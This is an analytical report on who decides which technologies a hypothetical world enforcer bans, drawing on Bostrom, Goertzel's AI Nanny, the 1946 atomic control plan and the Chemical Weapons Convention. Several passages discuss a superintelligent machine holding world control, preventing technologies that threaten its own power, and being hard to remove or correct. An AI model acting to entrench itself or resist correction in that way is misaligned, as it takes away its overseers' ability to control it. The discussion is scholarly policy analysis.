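# The power to classify technologies as dangerous under a narrow global enforcer

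## What a narrow global enforcer is and why it needs a list of dangers

A narrow global enforcer is a hypothetical world authority, human or machine, with the power to stop anyone on Earth and a mandate to use that power only to block technologies that could cause a global catastrophe. It would leave taxes, schools and ordinary crime to existing institutions. The idea comes from writing on existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects), where some writers doubt that separate states could keep a sufficiently dangerous invention under control. Much of its appeal is that people who would resist a world government might still accept an authority that only prevents catastrophes.

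Someone has to tell the enforcer which technologies are dangerous. The classification power is the authority to decide which technologies, materials or research count as dangerous and so fall under a ban or control. Because new technologies keep appearing, the holder of this power may have to use it continually. A standing right to decide what counts as dangerous research seems much broader than the enforcer's mandate.

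### The singleton and the subtle enforcer

The concept of a narrow global enforcer comes from the broader idea of a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can fend off any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, or even a moral code, provided that the code spreads everywhere and its followers enforce it on one another.

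Bostrom described something close to a narrow enforcer. He suggested that a machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, acting "merely as a subtle enforcer of certain background conditions" that guarantee security or serve some other minimal task of government. He added that it would be a mistake to expect every singleton to share the habits of large human bureaucracies, such as micromanaging and trying to expand their own powers. That is a fair warning about how a singleton might behave, but the subtle enforcer is still a singleton, so by definition it could control far more than it does, and only its goals are narrow.

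Bostrom also described what the world would lose under a bad singleton. Today, when a state stagnates, rivals can overtake it, some of its people can emigrate, and technologies from elsewhere eventually reach it. When one country wrongly classifies a harmless technology as dangerous and bans it, continued use in other countries reveals the mistake, but a worldwide ban would remove that comparison.

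### The urn of inventions

The main case for an enforcer comes from a later paper, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck. It cannot put a ball back once drawn.

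The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, civilisation will at some point attain a set of capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is the current state of the world, which has three features. States cannot police closely enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly reject. There is no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. Human motives vary so much that a few actors would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

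Devastation means any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 per cent lasting more than a decade. This is a high bar, since the two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population, and the Great Depression cut world GDP by an estimated 15 per cent or less. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

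Bostrom sorts the possible black balls into four types, and a classifier would have to look for all of them. Type-1 is a technology so destructive and so easy to use that a handful of malicious people could cause devastation, such as a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. Type-2a gives powerful actors a reason to cause destruction they are already capable of. Bostrom's example includes a technique for tracking missile submarines, which could make a nuclear first strike look safe. Type-2b lets a great many people each gain from a slightly damaging act, and the combined damage is ruinous, as in a far worse version of global warming. Type-0 has a hidden flaw that causes disaster even though everyone involved acted in good faith.

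A list of deadly objects would miss a submarine tracker, which kills nobody itself but is dangerous because of existing arsenals and the fears of the people who command them. Bostrom also defines "technology" very broadly, to include scientific ideas, institutional designs, ideologies and memes as well as machines. A good list would need deletions too, because a vulnerability can close again once somebody invents an adequate defence.

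Bostrom's proposals are narrower than some of his critics suppose. His hypothesis supports policing that can reliably suppress acts that a very large supermajority strongly disapproves of, and global governance that can settle disputes where failure would mean devastation. It does not support making states cooperate on many other matters. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay about Bostrom's paper, similarly pointed out that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary on the assumption that a particular biological black ball exists, a technology that could kill billions through a single malicious use.

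The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, was unpersuaded for other reasons. He had not seen a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage over time. He also objected to searching for new benefits of stronger governance without searching as hard for new dangers, and he recalled the lawyers' worry that extreme cases make bad law. Bostrom acknowledges that his paper contains almost nothing on the downsides of stronger governance, which may include the power to classify technologies as dangerous.

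### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed the most explicit design for a machine enforcer in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He imagined a system that would be about as much smarter than humans as humans are than apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of a massive force of robots. Its job would be to delay the Singularity, the point at which runaway technological change led by superhuman AI remakes the world, while people worked out how to go through it well.

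Goertzel sketched seven built-in goals for the Nanny. It would have strong inhibitions against modifying those goals and against rapidly changing its own general intelligence. It would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. It would help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of ordinary useful goods. It would prevent the development of technologies that threatened its ability to carry out its other goals. It would refrain from acts that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance, and it would keep an open mind when thoughtful humans suggested that it was misreading its instructions.

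The clause on technology covers any invention that would hinder the Nanny, whether or not it could cause a catastrophe. A cheap way of hiding from cameras might qualify, and so might an encryption method that the Nanny's surveillance could not break, though neither would kill anyone. Goertzel has a reason for the clause, since a guardian that anyone can disable cannot protect people. But any enforcer that has to stay in power needs some version of this clause, and far more things could weaken an enforcer than could devastate a civilisation.

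The time limit is not firm. Goertzel wrote that if 200 years passed without a solution, one obvious possibility would be to launch the Nanny again for a couple of hundred more. A year later, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012) allowed for a design that would forestall the Singularity forever.

Goertzel presented the Nanny partly as an answer to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had proposed "fine-grained relinquishment", which meant giving up the dangerous parts of technology and keeping the rest. Kurzweil conceded that the hardest issue was how finely the two could be separated. This is the problem of classifying technologies as dangerous, and Goertzel doubted that anyone could solve it without a machine like the Nanny.

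### From a list of dangers to control over research

Set out in steps, the argument from classification to broad control runs as follows.

1. Nobody knows the whole set of catastrophic technologies in advance.
2. A fixed control list (a list of items or activities that an authority bans, licenses or monitors) will therefore go out of date.
3. Someone must have the power to extend the list.
4. Whoever can extend the list can in principle put any research on it.
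5. A narrow mandate may therefore carry broad power over science and innovation.

In the urn metaphor, the colour of each ball is a complete surprise, so the ignorance in the opening premise is total. Bostrom thought this too crude. He suggested imagining balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour, and he named some technologies with a bad texture: laser isotope separation, which would make it easier to enrich uranium; bioweapons; and forms of geoengineering that would let a lone individual alter the climate. Part of the list can therefore be written in advance. But the clues can mislead even the best-placed experts. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, American scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They had assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute to the reaction. Both did, and the yield was 15 megatons.

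Somebody would also have to be able to add to the list quickly. Bostrom imagines that a laboratory published a paper last week and a blogger is explaining today how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction. That could leave only hours or days to respond, and hearings and appeals take longer.

The argument rests mainly on the claim that whoever can extend the list can forbid any research, which is easy to overstate. An authority set up to stop engineered plagues could not add astronomy to its list without everyone noticing the abuse. But the list can grow a great deal without any abuse, because so much technology is dual-use, meaning that it has both peaceful and harmful uses. In biology, for example, Bostrom would discourage amateur biohacking (perhaps by licensing), monitor staff in some kinds of laboratory, and have a few closely watched providers sell DNA synthesis as a service,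 so that not just anyone could buy a machine. Each measure is reasonable if the danger is real, but together they extend control from a weapon that nobody has made to the everyday equipment of a biology department.

A narrow global enforcer may forbid little today but be able to forbid much more by reclassifying technologies as dangerous. Its current list might hold three items, and most scientists might never meet an inspector, yet the law might let it extend the list to most of chemistry. Someone who judges the enforcer by its current list will call it narrow, but a researcher deciding whether to spend ten years on a neighbouring field has to consider what the enforcer could add.

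The gap between the two lists depends heavily on whether the rules allow or forbid new work by default. A default-permit rule allows new work until someone shows that it is dangerous, while a default-deny rule forbids it until someone shows that it is safe enough. Under either rule, the classifier can produce a false positive, by classifying a safe technology as dangerous, or a false negative, by classifying a dangerous one as safe. For an authority whose whole purpose is to stop black balls, a single false negative may end civilization, whereas a false positive loses a benefit that nobody ever sees. That asymmetry pushes the authority towards default-deny, even if the people in charge have no desire for power.

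In the most extreme version of this scheme, the enforcer needs no list of dangers because it controls every technology invented after a set date. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in the discussion of *Recent AI control posts*, imagined a "singleton-lite" with exclusive access to all technology invented after 1950. It would control powerful computers, chip factories and advanced chemical synthesis, and could leave most individuals alone, because only groups of hundreds could build a parallel industry in secret. Christiano meant the date as an analogy for some future cut-off, perhaps 2040, and stressed that he was describing a possibility, not recommending it. Licensing would still require some classification. One participant assumed that approved companies and laboratories would still use powerful computers, in ways that made clear they were not building AI, and somebody would have to judge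 whether each use met that condition.

### Three replies

The founders of a narrow enforcer could write a high threshold of harm into its mandate, such as Bostrom's figures. No classifier could honestly claim that a new pesticide or a gambling app was likely to kill 15 per cent of humanity. But the figures specify only how bad an outcome must be, not how probable. Bostrom describes a variant of the first atomic test in which careful calculation gives a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and settling the matter would take another ten years of study. To classify that technology, the mandate would also need a threshold of probability, and the probability of harm from an invention without precedent is somebody's judgement. Bostrom's other safeguard, the disapproval of a very large supermajority, works well for mass murder but less well for a line of research that the public has never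 heard of, especially where explaining the danger would spread it.

Another reply is that an enforcer may hold power without using it. Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, which Robert Sparrow drew on in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023), rejects this reply. On this theory, a person is unfree whenever someone else can interfere in their choices without regard to their interests, even if that someone treats them kindly, as a good owner treats a pet. The philosopher Morgan Luck, quoted in Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, disagrees, holding that domination by the right kind of agent need not make people less free if that agent seeks to give them as much freedom as possible while keeping the ability to interfere for the right reasons.

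Sparrow's point seems the stronger one for research, because scientists plan around what an authority might do as well as what it does. But it does not count against every authority. States already hold a near-monopoly on nuclear weapons, and Christiano asked what the relevant difference was for liberty. On Pettit's account, the answer depends on whether anything forces the authority to attend to the interests of the people it can stop.

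One reply is that review can bind the classifier. Bostrom discusses a parallel problem with surveillance, where a system kept on standby would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism" if the wrong people got hold of it. He suggests designing the system so that it cannot operate until several independent stakeholders give permission. Additions to a list of dangerous technologies could require the same kind of permission. Participants in the discussion with Christiano raised a harder problem. They asked how anyone would remove the singleton-lite from power, and what would counterbalance it when it alone had advanced technology. An outside court could rule against a singleton, but by definition it could not overpower one. The reviewers would therefore have to be part of the enforcement system, and the classifier would have to be unable to add to the list without their permission. The concept of a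 singleton does not rule this out, since Bostrom allows that its inhabitants or their elected representatives might decide its goals.

### Handing the judgement to a machine

Goertzel answers most of these worries by saying that the classifier need not be human. When critics asked how the Nanny would recognise a technology smarter than itself in time to stop it, he compared the Nanny to an intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimpanzees. He also dismissed the fear that power would corrupt the Nanny, arguing that the proverb describes human psychology, not intelligent systems in general.

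Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two researchers on AI risk, replied in 2012 that building a safe AI Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in building a fully friendly superintelligence. The Nanny is supposed to be easier to build and to give people more time to work on the superintelligence. Yet it too must keep its goals stable, interpret them as its makers intended and accept correction when it goes wrong, all while holding more power than any government in history. Goertzel concedes part of this. He calls specifying the goals precisely a tough problem without a perfect solution, and he admits that the Nanny might misinterpret even the instruction to stay open-minded about misinterpretation. He replies only "Oops" to the objection that someone might discover a fatal flaw just after the launch.

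If engineers solved those problems, a machine could read every paper on the day it appeared and forecast consequences better than any committee, which would make the factual part of the difficulty much smaller. But the facts would not settle what counts as a danger. Somebody would still have to decide how probable devastation must be before a ban is justified, over what period, and whether the lives that a forbidden medicine would have saved count against the ban. Bostrom regards a complete halt to technological development as an existential catastrophe in its own right, so a machine ordered to prevent existential catastrophes would have to count its own prohibitions as harms too, with a weight that somebody had chosen. The discretion would move from the officials who apply the definition to the people who write it. They would exercise it once, before seeing any cases, and their errors would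 be hard to repair because the machine is inhibited from altering its goals.

### Six questions for any classifier

Nobody can observe how a narrow global enforcer's list of dangers would grow, but governments, treaty bodies and scientists have spent some eighty years deciding which atoms, chemicals, exports, organisms, drugs and computer programs are too dangerous to leave uncontrolled. Their history can show whether such lists stay closed and what keeps them closed when they do, though it can't settle what a global enforcer would do, because none of these bodies had that much reach. This report compares the bodies by asking the same six questions about each.

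- Who decides: a legislature, officials, the scientists who do the work, a conference of states, or a machine?
- By what test? The classifier may look at what a thing is, what someone intends to do with it, how much of it there is, or how much harm it might cause.
- What do the rules presume about work that nobody has yet classified, and who has to prove the contrary?
- How does the line move, how fast, and is it as easy to take an item off the list as to put one on?
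- Who can overrule the classifier, and does that person or body see the evidence on which it relied?
- What happened to the scope over the years or, for a body that exists only on paper, what would its founding text let it become?

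## Atomic energy in 1946: dividing dangerous work from safe work

Seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima, five consultants to the US State Department drew up a list of dangerous technologies for a world authority to control. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity company, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The other three were executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. After seven weeks' work, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. The authority would own and run every dangerous atomic activity, while nations and companies could carry on the safe ones under licence. The proposal is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after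 Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the official whose committee oversaw the work. The financier Bernard Baruch presented an amended version to the United Nations in June 1946, but the Soviet Union opposed it, and the talks ended in stalemate in 1949 (Wu, 1972, *The Baruch Plan*).

The Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed giving an international authority only the dangerous part of atomic energy, because the consultants had rejected the alternatives. Outlawing atomic energy would have meant policing curiosity, which they thought impossible, and giving up a new source of power and perhaps treatments for cancer. They had no faith in a treaty that banned only bombs and relied on inspectors to catch cheats. They also argued that a world monopoly over the whole field would be hard to live under, and that resentment of it might lose the scheme its support.

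### The test and the two lists

Under the consultants' test, an activity is dangerous if it solves one of the three main problems of making an atomic bomb: obtaining the raw materials, producing enough fissionable material (the uranium-235 or plutonium that explodes), and making that material into a weapon. It is also dangerous if "subtle alterations" to the installation would solve one of them. Quantities too small to matter for a bomb are exempt.

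The test is broad. A bomb-maker cannot use uranium ore without enormous factories, yet mining it counts as dangerous because it solves one of the three problems. The phrase about alterations also covers plants that make nothing harmful now but that their operators could easily convert. The consultants sorted the field as follows.

| Activity | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Radioactive tracers in medicine, science and industry | Safe | No security reason to limit them |
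| Small reactors for research and for making radioactive materials | Safe | Too little material, and of the wrong quality, for a bomb |
| Large power reactors running on denatured fuel | Safe, but "more marginal" | Two or three years' work to turn one reactor's fuel into a few weapons |
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Dangerous | Supplies the raw material |
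| Enriching uranium (raising its share of uranium-235) | Dangerous | Produces bomb material |
| Running reactors that make plutonium and plants that extract it | Dangerous | Produces bomb material |
| Research and development on atomic explosives | Dangerous | Helps to turn the material into a weapon |

Both kinds of reactor on the safe list were to run on denatured fuel, which is uranium or plutonium mixed with another isotope that makes it unsuitable for bombs. Isotopes are forms of an element that differ in mass but behave alike chemically.

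### Banning the operation, whatever the motive

The ban would cover every operation on the dangerous list, whatever the operator's motive. The consultants reasoned that this would make violations much easier to detect. If a treaty allowed nations to mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who found a mine would have to work out where the ore was going. If only the authority could lawfully mine uranium, the existence of any other mine would be a violation. The same reasoning applied to reactors that made plutonium, because the plutonium could be used in a power station or a bomb.

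This rule would also have spared people much surveillance. Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that guarding a single nationally run enrichment plant against theft would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check individuals as well as instruments. Inspectors would also need to know where scientists, technologists and probably students were working. The consultants hoped that an authority that owned the mines and factories could do without most of this surveillance. The Chemical Weapons Convention later took the opposite approach with a purpose test, which bans items according to their intended use.

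The drawback of the rule is that a firm mining uranium for one of its few commercial uses would be breaking the law just as a bomb-maker would. The consultants expected the authority to supply such firms and to sell the vanadium and radium that came out of its mines. According to Wu, a member of Baruch's delegation pointed out that uranium might be a by-product of mines that mattered greatly to a country's economy. A ban on mining uranium could therefore give the authority a say over the mining of other metals. Baruch's team retreated from outright ownership of the deposits to a vaguer "dominion", with controls that varied from mine to mine.

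### A line that would not stay fixed

The consultants expected their lists to change. They wrote that the line between dangerous and safe work "will not stay fixed", that it might move in either direction, and that an agency could deserve confidence only if it was qualified to re-examine the line. For raw materials, they wanted arrangements that would hold for a decade or two. They listed only uranium and thorium, because uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, and thorium could yield explosive material once someone had enough uranium. If other materials proved usable, the authority would add them, which the consultants thought would be far easier than setting up the system.

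The consultants had ruled out fusion, the joining of light nuclei that powers the sun, as impossible on Earth for the foreseeable future, but that forecast soon looked doubtful. The following month, physicists met at Los Alamos to discuss a fusion bomb, according to the historian Gregg Herken's notes for chapter nine of *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. By the spring of 1951 the American programme had new hopes of building one, according to Hewlett and Duncan's official history, *Atomic Shield*. The Castle Bravo bomb of 1954 used lithium, which was not on the consultants' list. Controlling uranium, which was on the list, would still have stopped it, because a fusion bomb needs a fission explosion to set it off.

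To redraw the line, the authority would have to know more than the people it was watching. The consultants concluded that it must do the forbidden research itself, including research on atomic explosives. Inspectors cannot search for a factory that works on a principle they don't know. The enrichment plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee were huge and used enormous amounts of power, but no law of nature required that, and the authority had to be the first to know of any more compact method. The consultants also thought a body that only forbade things would attract poor recruits, and they compared its likely staff to the squads that had enforced Prohibition.

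This argument is hard to answer, but it means that the one body allowed to design atomic explosives would also advise the world on which work was too dangerous for anyone else, and outsiders would have trouble checking its advice. The consultants partly foresaw this. They wanted independent experts to take part even in the dangerous work, and they wanted the authority's plants spread among many countries so that no single country could gain an advantage by seizing those on its soil. An enforcer that applied the same reasoning to engineered plagues would have to run the kind of laboratories it forbade to everyone else.

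The consultants wanted the authority's charter to define the clear cases, and they called the cases in between one of the most difficult problems. Some changes might need the approval of individual nations, some might go to a UN body such as the Security Council, and the authority might settle others by itself, but the consultants did not say who would decide which.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report also raised the question of how the authority could withdraw a safe activity from national hands if new discoveries showed it to be dangerous, but offered only the belief that such problems were manageable. The authority would have some leverage, since it would own the reactor fuel and lease it to nations. But it is easier to ban a material that nobody uses than one already in use. By the time of such a discovery, a country might depend on its reactors for electricity, and its government might well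 refuse to give them up.

### Denaturing

The classification of power reactors as safe soon came into doubt. It relied on denaturing, which means adding an isotope that makes the explosive one harder to use in a bomb. The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so ordinary chemistry cannot separate them and a bomb-maker would need an isotope separation plant. Uranium is denatured by diluting uranium-235 with the much more common uranium-238. For plutonium, the main denaturant is plutonium-240, which builds up in a power reactor anyway and tends to set off a bomb too early.

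The consultants wrote that denatured material could not be used in an effective bomb by any method then known. Finding a better method would take a very major scientific effort, they said, but did not seem impossible in principle. They gave denaturing as an example of why the line between dangerous and safe work needed constant reconsideration. Public discussion was less careful. Time called denaturing the "heart & soul" of the report and added that only a handful of insiders knew how it was done.

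The State Department published the report on 28 March 1946. Twelve days later the Department of State (1946) issued a statement by twelve scientists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Two of them, Oppenheimer and the chemist Charles Thomas, had helped to write the report. The twelve said that control based solely on denaturing could not provide adequate safety, and that no such claim had been made in the report. In some cases denaturing would greatly weaken a bomb but not prevent one from being made. Building separation plants and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. If the plants already existed, significant production might take only months. Without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed, it would be unwise to rely on denaturing for even a year's delay.

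The safety of denatured fuel therefore depended on what else a country owned. A country with an enrichment plant might be able to make a bomb from the uranium in months, while one without a plant might need years. A list that classifies materials one at a time cannot easily account for this.

Later evidence undermined the safe classification more for plutonium than for uranium, and for plutonium it proved to be a false negative. According to *Lecture 5 Part 1* (2021) of the online course Nuclear Policy 101, several of the scientists advising the consultants already knew in 1946 that better bomb designs might overcome early detonation, and tests in the late 1940s proved that they could. Plutonium from power reactors can produce explosions of several kilotons or more. Jones (2018), in *Reactor Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons*, likewise rejects any sharp division between usable weapon-grade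 plutonium and unusable reactor-grade plutonium.

Low-enriched uranium still cannot make a bomb without further enrichment, but this barrier holds only while enrichment plants are absent or under reliable control, and today's rules allow nations to own them. Wu found in 1972 that denaturing had not been demonstrated in practice after 25 years. The teaching slides for Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) list nuclear power plants under the heading "on 2nd thought, not so safe".

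Secrecy made the original judgement harder to check. The twelve scientists blamed the public's confusion on technical facts they could not release. The consultants could say that thorium might yield an explosive but could not explain how, because, as Wu notes, its conversion into fissionable uranium-233 was still classified. The US Atomic Energy Act, passed later in 1946, made such information secret from the moment it was created ("born secret"). The consultants had urged political leaders to test the report's conclusions for themselves with expert help, but few people outside the project had access to the evidence.

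### How narrow the mandate was

The authority's mandate over scientists was fairly narrow. All research except work on explosives would stay in national and private hands, and the consultants wanted the authority to encourage it. They told the charter's drafters to avoid giving the authority any activity that security did not require. Scientists who wanted a research reactor would still have had to get the design approved and lease the fuel, a modest burden compared with a ban.

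For industry it was much broader. The safe power reactors would run on material that only dangerous reactors and plants could produce, and making that material would also generate power. The consultants estimated that each kilowatt from a safe reactor would require about one kilowatt from a dangerous one, so if atomic power grew large, about half of it would be an international monopoly. A body set up to prevent atomic war would then have been one of the world's largest electricity producers, deciding where to build its plants and how to sell their output. The Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko objected that international ownership would lead to interference in nations' internal affairs. His government was secretly building its own bomb, but the consultants themselves acknowledged that the authority's decisions would have serious social and economic implications.

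The figure of one half also depended on denaturing. If the authority had accepted the later evidence and moved power reactors to the dangerous list, its share of atomic power would have risen from about half to nearly all. A technical finding about plutonium would have given it much of the monopoly that the consultants had called hard to live under, even if nobody had changed its mandate or acted in bad faith.

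The authority would not have had the force to impose such a change. Barnard and colleagues expected any UN guard at its plants to be little more than a token. If a nation seized a plant, they relied on the others to respond. The authority would have had far less force than a narrow global enforcer, which could have taken over the reactors even if their owners objected.

The scheme also assumed that uranium was scarce. The consultants admitted that control would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron, but they took comfort from geologists' view that rich uranium deposits occurred only under special conditions. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), by the 1950s uranium had turned out to be more abundant than people had believed, and controlling the mines was no longer workable. The consultants had hoped that their surveyors would need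 access to fewer places as the search went on, but to enforce the same ban, the authority would have needed access to more and more.

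## The Chemical Weapons Convention: a ban defined by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, bans chemicals according to their owner's intended use, whereas the consultants of 1946 wanted to ban dangerous operations whatever the motive. Its 193 member states belong to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which collects declarations from governments, inspects chemical plants and has overseen the destruction of declared stockpiles. If a purpose test works for chemicals, a narrow global enforcer might apply one to every technology and not need a list of dangerous ones.

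### The purpose test

In the OPCW's published text, Article II of the treaty defines toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". The exception applies only if their types and quantities are consistent with those purposes. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its chemical action on life processes, regardless of its origin or how it was made. A precursor is any reactant that takes part in any stage of making a toxic chemical.

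The convention permits four kinds of purpose. The broadest is peaceful use, including industry, farming, research and medicine. The others are protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons, military uses that do not rely on toxicity as a method of warfare, and law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

The condition about types and quantities matters because owners can lie about their intentions. A pesticide company may store tonnes of a poisonous ingredient that it sells to farmers. If a laboratory stored tonnes of a nerve agent and called it research, an inspector could reject that explanation without knowing anyone's intentions, because no laboratory needs that much for research.

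Read literally, the definition is a default-deny rule, since every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner has a permitted purpose. But the permitted purposes are so broad that in practice most chemists work under a default-permit rule and can make a new compound without asking anyone.

The definition names no chemicals, so it covers a new poison as soon as anyone makes it for use as a weapon. In March 2018, someone tried to murder the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a class of nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. The Novichoks were on none of the treaty's lists at the time, but the treaty already prohibited their use as weapons, so nobody had to classify them first.

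### Why lists returned

Inspectors cannot use a purpose test to choose which of the world's many chemical plants to visit, so the treaty has an annex with three lists, called schedules, of chemicals that governments must declare and inspectors may check. Schedule 1 covers toxic chemicals that have little or no peaceful purpose and that states developed or used primarily as weapons, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for students. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but are not made in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry may make in bulk.

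Listing a chemical also limits what states may do with it. States may make and hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and no state may have more than one tonne of them in total. Adding a chemical with an industrial use to Schedule 1 would therefore end that use. A chemical on any schedule cannot count as a riot control agent under Article II, however mild its effects.

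For production plants, the treaty combines the list with a test of quantity and purpose. A plant that has made Schedule 1 chemicals since 1946 can count as a chemical weapons production facility. So can one that has made an unlisted chemical with a potential use in weapons, if the country has no permitted use for more than one tonne of it a year. This prevents a government from escaping scrutiny by choosing an unlisted poison. Plants with a capacity below one tonne are exempt. Plants that make the chemical as an unavoidable by-product of permitted work are also exempt, provided that it makes up no more than 3 per cent of the total product and the plant is open to inspection.

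### How states change a schedule

The founders made the schedules much easier to change than the ban itself. Under Article XV, a majority of all member states must vote for an ordinary amendment, none may vote against it, and every state that voted for it must then ratify it. A change to the schedules needs no ratification.

Any member state may propose a change to the treaty's lists of chemicals. The Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff, has 60 days to evaluate the consequences. The Executive Council, a smaller group of member states, must make its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal. If the Council favours the change and no state objects in the following 90 days, the change passes. A single objection sends the matter to the Conference of the States Parties, the annual meeting of all members, which tries to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority.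 The change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General notifies members of its approval. The steps are the same for adding and removing a chemical.

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board reviews new developments and advises the Director-General, but scientists have no vote, and governments decide what to do with the advice. The inspectors who apply the schedules cannot change them either. The drug treaties take this separation further by giving listing and enforcement to different bodies.

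For 22 years no state managed to add a chemical to the schedules or remove one. The first successful proposal followed the Salisbury poisoning. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands submitted it on 16 October 2018, according to the OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019), and Russia proposed its own additions. According to CBW Events (2019), Russia objected to one of the Council's two recommendations on 9 April 2019 and Burundi objected to the other, so both proposals went to the Conference. Russia later suggested changes to part of its proposal, and the United States and Britain responded favourably.

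The Conference adopted both proposals by consensus on 27 November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020. They added specific compounds and families of chemicals to Schedule 1. According to Chemistry World, there were five families, including the Novichoks. A family entry covers many related compounds, so it is harder to evade the schedule by slightly changing a molecule. The toxicologist Alastair Hay, quoted in The Wire, said the OPCW could now "keep tabs on these chemicals".

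Adding Novichoks to the schedules took about 20 months from proposal to entry into force, even though the weapons predated the treaty. A dangerous discovery that spreads within days, as in Bostrom's example, would have spread long before this procedure finished. The delay mattered less for Novichoks because the purpose test had outlawed their use all along. If the ban had depended on the schedules, it would have left them out for more than two decades.

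Bargaining also affected what went on the list. According to Daryl Kimball, in *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia dropped its objection to listing the Novichoks after other states accepted its proposal to list other types of chemical. That does not mean the extra chemicals were harmless, but scientific advice alone did not determine when they were added.

### The dispute over law enforcement

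Under a purpose test, states can agree that a chemical is toxic and still disagree about whether a particular use is permitted. In October 2002, Russian special forces ended a siege at the Dubrovka Theatre in Moscow by releasing aerosolized chemicals that act on the central nervous system. The chemicals killed 125 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*. Law enforcement is a permitted purpose, but the treaty also requires the type and quantity of a chemical to be consistent with that purpose.

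On 1 December 2021 the Conference adopted the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), a decision that such use "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". The vote was 85 to 10, with 33 abstentions. China and Russia voted against.

The sponsors relied on findings by the Scientific Advisory Board. Doctors can use some of these chemicals safely as medicines under controlled conditions, but the margin of safety can be very small when they are released as an aerosol, because the cloud spreads unevenly, people react differently to the same dose, and the police need the chemical to work quickly. The Board also found that the chemicals do not meet the treaty's definition of a riot control agent, whose effects must disappear soon after exposure ends.

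Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, complained that the decision contradicted the treaty and did not specify which chemicals it covered, TASS reported. He said there were about 10,000 such substances, used in agriculture, pharmaceuticals and elsewhere. His point about these other uses is weak, because the decision applies only to aerosols in law enforcement.

His claim that it ran counter to the treaty is harder to dismiss. If the purpose test already forbade the practice, the Conference was only confirming the ban. If it did not, a majority had narrowed a permitted purpose without using the amendment procedure, in which any one of the ten opponents could have blocked the change. The sponsors seem to have the better reading of the text, since the condition on types and quantities must rule out some chemicals for police use, and a chemical with such a small margin of safety is a strong candidate.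 But they needed a vote, 19 years after the siege, to settle what the purpose test meant.

They also had reasons beyond police practice. The US State Department's *Condition 10(C) Report* describes the decision as partly a response to concerns that Iran and Russia were pursuing these chemicals for offensive purposes. A government could develop a weapon and claim it was for law enforcement, so the states that define the permitted purposes have some of the same power as those that write the schedules.

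The Conference based its understanding on the current state of science and asked that the Scientific Advisory Board keep reviewing these chemicals and report at least once for every review conference. Future findings about safety could reopen the question of which of them the police may use.

### Molecules that nobody has listed

In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins described a demonstration in which a commercial drug-discovery model generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be very toxic. Some were related to known chemical warfare agents, while others appeared on no control list. The researchers made none of the molecules. Turning such a prediction into a weapon has traditionally required practical experience, precursors and specialised equipment, according to the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

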